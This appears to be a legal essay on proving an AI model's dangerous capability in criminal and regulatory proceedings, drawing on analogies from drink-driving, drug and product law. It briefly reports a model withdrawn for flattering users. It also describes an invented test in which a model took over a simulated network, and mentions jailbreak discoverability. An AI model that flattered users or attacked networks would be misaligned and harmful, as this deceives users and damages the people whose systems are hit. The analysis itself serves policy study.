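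Another option is to define the offence by the later test, as some scientists cited in *Mata* recommended for drink-driving. Pennsylvania tried this with a limit that applied for three hours after driving. Its highest court struck the law down in *Commonwealth v. Barud* (1996), partly because it could punish people who had been under the limit while driving, though the court upheld a narrower two-hour version in 2007. Legislators who wrote a similar AI law would have to justify criminally punishing a company for what somebody else's harness made possible two months later.

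### What the developer should have foreseen

Prosecutors will say that the company should have expected the model to score higher later. The GPT-5 system card, in a passage that de Moor and Ziegler quote, says OpenAI's results are likely "lower bounds" because better software around the model could raise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release can't anticipate every way a model may fail. But a developer can know that scores tend to rise without knowing that this model will pass a particular threshold. If that general knowledge were enough to prove recklessness, almost any developer of a capable model could be called reckless, even one that had tested it thoroughly.

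A better test is how easily the company could have found the method that worked. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks partly by "discoverability", which is low if a technique takes specialist knowledge and high if it is already widely known online. A jury could consider how discoverable a harness was on release day. The company would have little excuse for not trying a public harness that its own customers used. If specialists took six months to write one in private, the company could fairly say that it hadn't foreseen it.

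Jurors who know what happened may find it hard to judge fairly whether a developer should have foreseen a capability found only after release. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, published in 1995, about a quarter of the participants deciding beforehand thought a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, more than half thought the city had been negligent in not paying. Telling people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference, so a similar instruction from the judge may not help much.

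The defence could ask the judge to exclude the September attack and admit only the release-day test. That would be reasonable if the two results agree, since the prosecutor would lose little. But if the release-day test doesn't show the capability, the later attack may be her only evidence, and the risk of hindsight bias is then greatest.

The company will also argue that it had no fair notice. Due process requires a criminal law to give people a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, and nobody could know in March what harness would exist in October. Prosecutors would cite *Nash v. United States* (1913), an antitrust case in which Justice Holmes wrote that people's fates often depend on correctly estimating a matter of degree. *Nash* is a good answer if the offence concerns the model's ability in March, which the company could at least have investigated, but a poor one if the offence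 depends on software nobody had written yet.

### Treating release as a continuing act

Prosecutors could avoid most of these problems by charging conduct from a later date. A company that runs a model on its own servers supplies it again each time a customer sends a request. If the researcher told the company about the September attack and the company kept selling the model unchanged, prosecutors could charge it with supplying the model in October. The October test would then be evidence of what the model could do at the time of the alleged offence, and the company would already have known about the attack.

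Failing to stop a danger is sometimes a crime. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep in a house with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and did nothing when he became aware of it. American consumer legislation puts a similar duty on companies. Sellers must report a dangerous defect to the regulator within 24 hours of learning about it, although they usually have up to ten working days to investigate first. In November 2023 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted two executives who had failed to report promptly that the dehumidifiers they sold could catch fire.

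A court might refuse to read a continuing duty into a law that only mentions release. In *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that failing to register for the draft wasn't a continuing crime, so the time limit for prosecuting it had run out. The Court said a crime continues only if the statute says so explicitly or the nature of the crime shows that Congress must have meant it to, so Congress would do better to state the duty in the statute.

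It would then have to decide what counts as discovery. If XBOW's article had counted on 15 August 2025, OpenAI might have had to withdraw GPT-5 because of a vendor's unchecked claim about its own product. If only the developer's confirmation counted, a company could avoid the duty by never checking. A short period for investigation, as for household appliances, would deal with both problems fairly well, provided the company had to investigate any credible report.

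Withdrawal is also much easier for some developers than others. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o soon after release because the model flattered users too much. A company that had published its model's weights could warn people and stop hosting the model, but the copies people had already downloaded would go on working. A duty to withdraw would therefore fall most heavily on developers that had kept control of their models, and might encourage some of them to publish the weights instead.

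## Whether the evidence can reach proof beyond reasonable doubt

A prosecutor can avoid most arguments about later discoveries by testing the released version in the week it goes on sale. Suppose one has done so, in a second invented case that can run from the charge to the appeal. The company stands accused of deploying a model "capable of completing a multi-stage network attack without human help", and the invented statute requires it to have been reckless about that ability. The jury hears three pieces of evidence:

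- A government engineer ran the model ten times in a simulated company network, with its safeguards off. It took over the network three times.
- The company's expert tried the same attack twenty times on the product as sold, with its safeguards on. Every attempt failed.
- The company wrote in its system card that it "cannot rule out" that the model could carry out such an attack.

Neither expert disputes the other's logs, and their results don't conflict. If the safeguards made no difference and the set-ups were otherwise the same, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all three successes in the thirty runs fell among the government's ten. The experts seem to have measured different things, and the verdict depends on which one the statute covers.

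### Three meanings of "capable"

The judge decides what the word means and instructs the jury accordingly. She could choose any of these:

| Meaning of "capable" | What the jurors must be sure of | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the model can do it in some set-up | At least one of the three successes was a real, unaided attack | They could convict |
| Product: a customer can make it do it | Somebody could get the attack out of the version on sale | They should acquit, unless the prosecutor proves a way past the safeguards |
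| Dependability: it usually succeeds | It would succeed in more than half its attempts | They must acquit |

The dependability reading is the easiest to apply, because no juror could be sure of it from three successes in ten.

On the product reading, the prosecutor will point out that twenty failures don't prove the product is safe. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the attack success rate is still about 14 per cent, and if one attack in a hundred succeeded, twenty in a row would fail about 82 per cent of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's complaint about too few test runs therefore applies to the company's expert. That complaint would matter to a regulator who wanted proof of safety, but a criminal defendant doesn't have to prove the product is safe. The prosecutor needs a witness who got past the safeguards, or good evidence that an ordinary customer could.

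It is hard to decide whether the statute refers to the model's underlying ability or to the product as released. "Deploying" suggests that Congress was thinking of what reaches the public, while "model" suggests the weights. In *Moore v Gooderham* (1960), English judges read a similar word broadly, holding that an airgun was a "lethal" weapon if it could cause an injury from which somebody might die, whether or not its maker meant it to. An American defendant would cite the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve serious doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Judges apply that rule only when other methods of interpretation leave the doubt unresolved, so it may not help the company.

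### Which doubts are reasonable

Many federal judges use the Federal Judicial Center's wording to tell jurors that the proof must leave them "firmly convinced" of guilt and that they must acquit if they see a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. Suppose the judge has chosen the ability reading and the company's lawyer raises five doubts.

The possibility that the model succeeded by luck does not raise a reasonable doubt here, because an attack with dozens of steps doesn't happen by accident, and the logs show the model reading a stolen password and then using it. The objection that ten runs are too few also fails, because the charge does not depend on how often the model succeeds.

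She then suggests that the scoring program made a mistake. A juror should take that seriously if the engineer hasn't read the three logs. If the engineer has read them and can explain every command, a mistake is only a theoretical possibility.

The defence has a stronger argument about the words "without human help". The engineer placed the model on a machine inside the network, told it what to do and wrote the harness that kept it going. If breaking in from outside is one of the stages, a person did that stage for the model. The judge could tell the jurors that "help" means help during the attack, but the prosecutor would do better to have the engineer start some runs from outside the network.

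Finally, the network wasn't real, so it is reasonable to doubt whether the model could attack any working network. The government has to address that doubt, for example by calling an administrator who has seen the same weaknesses in real offices. It doesn't have to show that the model could attack a bank, since the statute doesn't mention banks.

The jurors must also be sure that the company was reckless. The phrase "cannot rule out" shows that the company was aware of a risk, but its lawyer will say that the safeguards made the risk justifiable. Some jurors may agree even if they are certain that the model had the capability. On this evidence, recklessness could be harder to prove than the capability.

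### The verdict and the appeal

When the prosecution finishes, the company asks the judge to acquit for lack of evidence. She has good reason to wait until the jury returns its verdict. In *Evans v. Michigan* (2013), a trial judge acquitted an arson defendant mid-trial because he wrongly thought the state had to prove that the burned building wasn't a dwelling. The Supreme Court held that the acquittal was final despite the mistake. An acquittal here would be just as final if the judge granted it mid-trial because she wrongly took "capable" to mean dependable. If she acquits after a guilty verdict, the government can appeal.

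Suppose the network administrator testifies, the engineer has read her logs, and the jurors convict. The company appeals, arguing that the evidence was insufficient.

The Supreme Court set the standard in *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979). An appeal court must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court upheld James Jackson's conviction for murdering a woman who had befriended him while he was in jail, despite his claim that he had been too drunk to plan the killing.

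This review is narrow. The judges don't ask whether they would have convicted, and they assume that the jurors believed the government's engineer wherever the evidence conflicted, so the company's twenty failures hardly count. The review still protects defendants when prosecutors offer no proof of an element of the crime. For example, if the statute had required a dangerous *product* and the government had offered only its three runs, the conviction should be overturned, because no evidence would connect those runs to the version on sale.

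The company's better argument is about law, because an appeal court decides for itself what "capable" means. If the court chose the product reading, it would set the conviction aside. The company would also ask it to find the evidence insufficient, because under *Burks v. United States* (1978) that finding bars a second trial, whereas a wrong instruction usually doesn't. Here, though, the appeal court agrees with the trial judge's reading of "capable", and the conviction stands.

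Under *R v Galbraith* (1981), an English judge must stop a trial when the prosecution's evidence, taken at its highest, could not properly support a conviction.

### A true number stated wrongly

A jury can also convict on a misdescribed figure. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), Nevada prosecutors accused Troy Brown of assaulting a nine-year-old girl. Their expert testified that a randomly chosen person would match the DNA from the crime about once in three million times. The prosecutor then got her to agree that there was a 99.99967 per cent chance that the DNA was Brown's. This was the prosecutor's fallacy, because it treated the chance that an innocent person would match as the chance that the DNA was not Brown's. The expert also greatly understated the chance that one of Brown's four brothers would match.

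Eleven years after the trial, Brown's lawyers produced another scientist's report explaining the errors. Lower federal courts relied on it to find the evidence insufficient, but the Supreme Court reversed them. *Jackson* review covers only the evidence the jurors heard, so the lower courts should not have considered the new report. The Court added that the DNA was still powerful evidence even with the errors corrected.

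The prosecutor in the AI trial could make the same mistake. She might argue that, because random grading errors would produce three passes in ten only 1 per cent of the time, it is 99 per cent certain that the model is capable. She might also say that the company's own expert admits a 14 per cent chance that the product can attack a network. The 14 per cent is a success rate that the twenty failures don't quite rule out, not the probability that the product has the capability.

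Correcting the error might weaken the prosecution's case more here than it did in Brown's. One in three million is very strong evidence even when an expert states it properly, but one in a hundred isn't. The one in a hundred figure also leaves out likelier innocent explanations, such as a password left on the wrong machine, much as the figure in Brown's case left out his brothers. Appeal courts won't correct these problems, so the defence has to object at trial and have its own statistician ready.

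### Experts who disagree about a drug

Drug prosecutors already try cases in which experts disagree about what a new drug does. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly to make one that is not on any list of banned drugs. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, federal law treats a drug meant for human consumption like a banned one if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be substantially similar to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists, and it must have a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

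Often nobody has given the new drug to people in a controlled study. The government's pharmacologist may instead rely on proxy tasks, such as measuring how strongly it binds to receptors in a dish and testing it on rats trained to press one lever after a dose of the banned drug and another after salt water. The defence expert says that rats aren't people, or that the two molecules look less alike than the government claims, and the jurors choose between the experts. Because of *Jackson*, a conviction will usually survive if one qualified expert supported it.

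In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a Colorado federal judge dismissed charges over a drug called AET. The judge found the federal Analogue Act too vague as applied to AET, partly because scientists couldn't agree even on a method for judging structural similarity. Most courts since then have upheld the Act and left the disagreement to the jury. A court that followed them would probably let jurors decide whether a mock-up resembles an office, but *Forbes* would help a company charged under a phrase like "most domains", because there is no agreed way to count domains.

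In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller of powders known as bath salts had to know to be convicted. It held that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. If a court applied the same rule to AI, an executive who had read the three successful logs couldn't defend himself by saying he had never heard of the statute. That defense would probably still work for an executive who knew only that the model was good at programming.

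The Act also lets prosecutors prove what the seller claimed about the drug instead of proving its effects. An AI statute could likewise cover a model that its developer *represents* as able to attack networks. This would be easy to prove and fair to a company that advertised the ability, but it would also cover harmless products whose developers exaggerated, and it would miss dangerous models whose developers did not mention the ability.

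### Letting jurors infer the ability

Congress could make proof easier by telling jurors what they may conclude from a test. A permissive presumption lets them infer one fact from another without requiring it. A mandatory presumption requires them to, at least unless the defendant shows otherwise.

The Supreme Court upheld a permissive presumption by five votes to four in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979). New York police had stopped a car carrying three men and a sixteen-year-old girl, and saw two large handguns in the girl's open handbag. State law let jurors presume from the guns' presence that everybody in the car possessed them. The Court approved the presumption because jurors could reject it and, on those facts, possession was more likely than not to follow from the guns' presence. It added that prosecutors can't rest a case entirely on such a presumption unless the proven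 fact is enough to support it beyond a reasonable doubt.

A law might allow jurors to infer from a model's success on a listed test that the model can attack real networks. If seven in ten models that pass the test had that ability, the inference would be more likely than not to be correct. It could then support a case that included other evidence, but it could not prove the ability beyond reasonable doubt on its own. The true figure could be nine in ten or four in ten. Until someone has checked the test against models whose abilities are known, a court has no good basis for finding the inference rational.

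A mandatory presumption about an element of a crime is unconstitutional. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the murder conviction because the jurors might have thought they had to find intent, or had to do so unless David Sandstrom disproved it. A statute that treated passing the listed test as conclusive proof of a wider ability would have the same fault.

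Judges also reject permissive inferences that don't make sense. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), two Oklahoma shopkeepers had sold incense containing a synthetic drug. The trial judge told the jurors that they could infer the men knew about the drug's chemical structure from their knowledge of its effects. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Gorsuch, reversed the convictions because a shopkeeper can learn little about a drug's chemical structure from its effects. The men had also offered to let the authorities test the incense, and to stop selling it in the meantime. By the same reasoning, if executives knew a model could write good code, jurors shouldn't infer from this that they knew it could attack networks.

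### Making the company prove a defence

Congress could instead define the offence narrowly and make the accused prove the remaining issues as defences. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance to reduce the crime to manslaughter, because the disturbance didn't contradict any element of murder. Two years earlier, in *Mullaney v. Wilbur*, it had refused to let Maine presume malice from an intentional killing and make the defendant disprove it.

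An AI statute could follow *Patterson* by making it an offence to deploy a model that has completed a listed attack test, with a defence for a developer who proves that its safeguards would stop ordinary users. The government's three successes would then prove the main element. The developer would have to prove that its safeguards probably work. Its expert's failure to get round them in all twenty attempts would be reasonable initial evidence, but the developer would also have to answer the prosecutor's questions about the expert's skill.

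This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the safeguards. It also means that a jury could convict a company whose product was probably safe, because the company couldn't quite prove it. If the jurors thought the safeguards were as likely to work as not, they would have to convict. The choice of test would also matter a great deal, since Congress could pick one that almost any good coding model passes. The Court said in *Patterson* that there are limits on how far states may redefine crimes this way, but it has never said clearly what they are.

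A milder version would make the company produce some evidence that its safeguards work, and the prosecution would then have to disprove the defence beyond a reasonable doubt. English judges have sometimes read statutes this way to protect the presumption of innocence, as the House of Lords did with drug possession in *R v Lambert* (2001). They have left the burden of proof on the defendant in other cases, so it isn't certain how they would read the defence available to people who possess or supply an abuse-image generator. The milder rule seems better for AI safeguards, because the company would still have to disclose its evidence and a juror with a reasonable doubt could vote to acquit.

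### Punishing silence and lies

Drink-driving law deals with drivers who refuse to be tested by making the refusal an offence. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish drivers who refuse a breath test after a lawful arrest, but not those who refuse a warrantless blood test.

The AI equivalent is an offence of releasing a model without running the required tests. The prosecutor would have to prove that the law covered the model, that the company released it, and that no test had taken place. She wouldn't need an expert on network attacks. The company would have clear notice of its duty, which it might not have under a statute about what its model is "capable" of.

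Under this offence, a company could face punishment over a harmless model. A fine or a short sentence might be proportionate to that, but twenty years wouldn't be. The offence also wouldn't cover a company that tested properly, saw the model succeed three times and released it anyway. It would encourage minimal testing unless a regulator set minimum standards for the test budget and harness.

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) supports civil penalties for developers that fail to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. The framework would also prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements about those duties.

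Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 over its emissions tests, prosecutors had to prove that the company had cheated and misled the regulators, but not that the fumes had made any particular person ill.

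Statements that are true but misleading are harder to prosecute. Patrick Thompson, a Chicago politician, truthfully told a loan company that he had borrowed $110,000, but left out that he had later borrowed more. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025) the Supreme Court held that a law against false statements to influence certain financial institutions and regulators doesn't cover statements that are misleading but not false. Anthropic's wording would cover a developer telling CAISI that its model "failed every network test we ran" without adding that each attempt had a $5 budget.

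A prosecutor may also have to prove capability when the charge is lying. If the company wrote that its model can't attack a network, she has to prove that it can. But she needs only the records to show that the company ran four tests when it claimed to have run forty. Congress could help her by requiring developers to report what they did and what happened, with their conclusions in a separate section.

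### Orders to stop, and who decides

A government could instead use civil law to order the company to withdraw the model, and make it a crime to disobey the order. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, would work this way. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

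The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to share the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. He could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on a new finding. Wilfully violating either order would carry up to ten years in prison, and the civil penalty would be up to $10 million a day.

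The bill's definitions don't explain "adequate evidence". Federal purchasing rules use the phrase for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Three successes in ten and a "cannot rule out" statement would probably meet that standard for showing that the model can attack a network. But the Secretary would also have to show a risk of huge damage, and three break-ins to a small simulated company are little evidence of that. The same evidence could therefore support a conviction under the ability reading of the invented statute and still be too weak for an emergency order.

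The FRONTIER Act would license outside auditors, and it requires much stronger proof in lawsuits against them than it does for an emergency order. Anyone who sued an auditor for wilful misconduct would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. A lower standard for emergency orders is sensible, because they are temporary and delay may be dangerous. But six months may be a long time for a company to have its main product off the market, and Congress could reasonably require clear and convincing evidence for renewals.

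As with export controls, jurors at a trial for defying an emergency order wouldn't decide whether the model was dangerous. That makes the case easy to prosecute and gives the accused very clear notice, but it leaves an official to decide the hardest question. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and explained his reasoning, so a company with a better expert might still lose.

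The bill also bars courts from re-examining a final order's validity in an enforcement "action". Prosecutors would argue that this covers criminal trials, since the criminal penalty is in the same subsection, and defendants would argue that "action" means a civil suit. The Supreme Court allowed a similar bar in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), where meat dealers accused of breaking wartime price controls couldn't challenge the controls at trial because Congress had given them a separate court for such challenges.

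A *provisional* order is more troubling because, apart from constitutional claims against the law itself, no court could review it until the Secretary issued a final one. If he never did, an executive could face prison for defying an order that no judge had been able to examine. Drug law gives the accused more protection. The Attorney General can temporarily add a new drug to the banned list, but the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant may challenge the listing at his criminal trial. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that when an official decision plays a critical part in a criminal conviction, the accused must have had some meaningful review of it.

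Anthropic has proposed that a judge decide whether to suspend a model. In October it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The thresholds would be about the same, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even after determining that a model posed an imminent risk, Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it, and no other agency could halt it.

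The company could then cross-examine the government's engineer and call its own expert before losing its product. If the draft sets no special standard of proof, the judge would presumably decide whether the risk more likely than not meets the definition. This court process is slower but fairer to the developer than a hearing before an officer whom the Secretary picks. Anthropic's June framework addresses the delay with fast-tracked lawsuits and provisional measures that lapse if a court doesn't uphold them.

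Another option in the framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as missing reports or an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own assessment. The three successes in the invented case then wouldn't be enough by themselves, because a government engineer ran the tests. An independent evaluator would have to reach the same conclusion. The draft would let the developer pay that evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

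Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits because it lost the use of two models for nearly three weeks in June after a government letter that gave no details. That experience is also a fair argument for the limits. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a debate about letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would put the burden on the developers. A regulator can ask for that without proving that any model is dangerous, and a company that refused could face a penalty. The twenty failures that might reassure a criminal jury would be weak evidence of reasonable steps,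 so the company would have good reason to run a few hundred more tests.

None of these proposals is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released new bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She could still add a sentence letting anyone accused of defying a provisional order contest that order at trial. The government would lose little, since the Secretary would already have written down his reasons.
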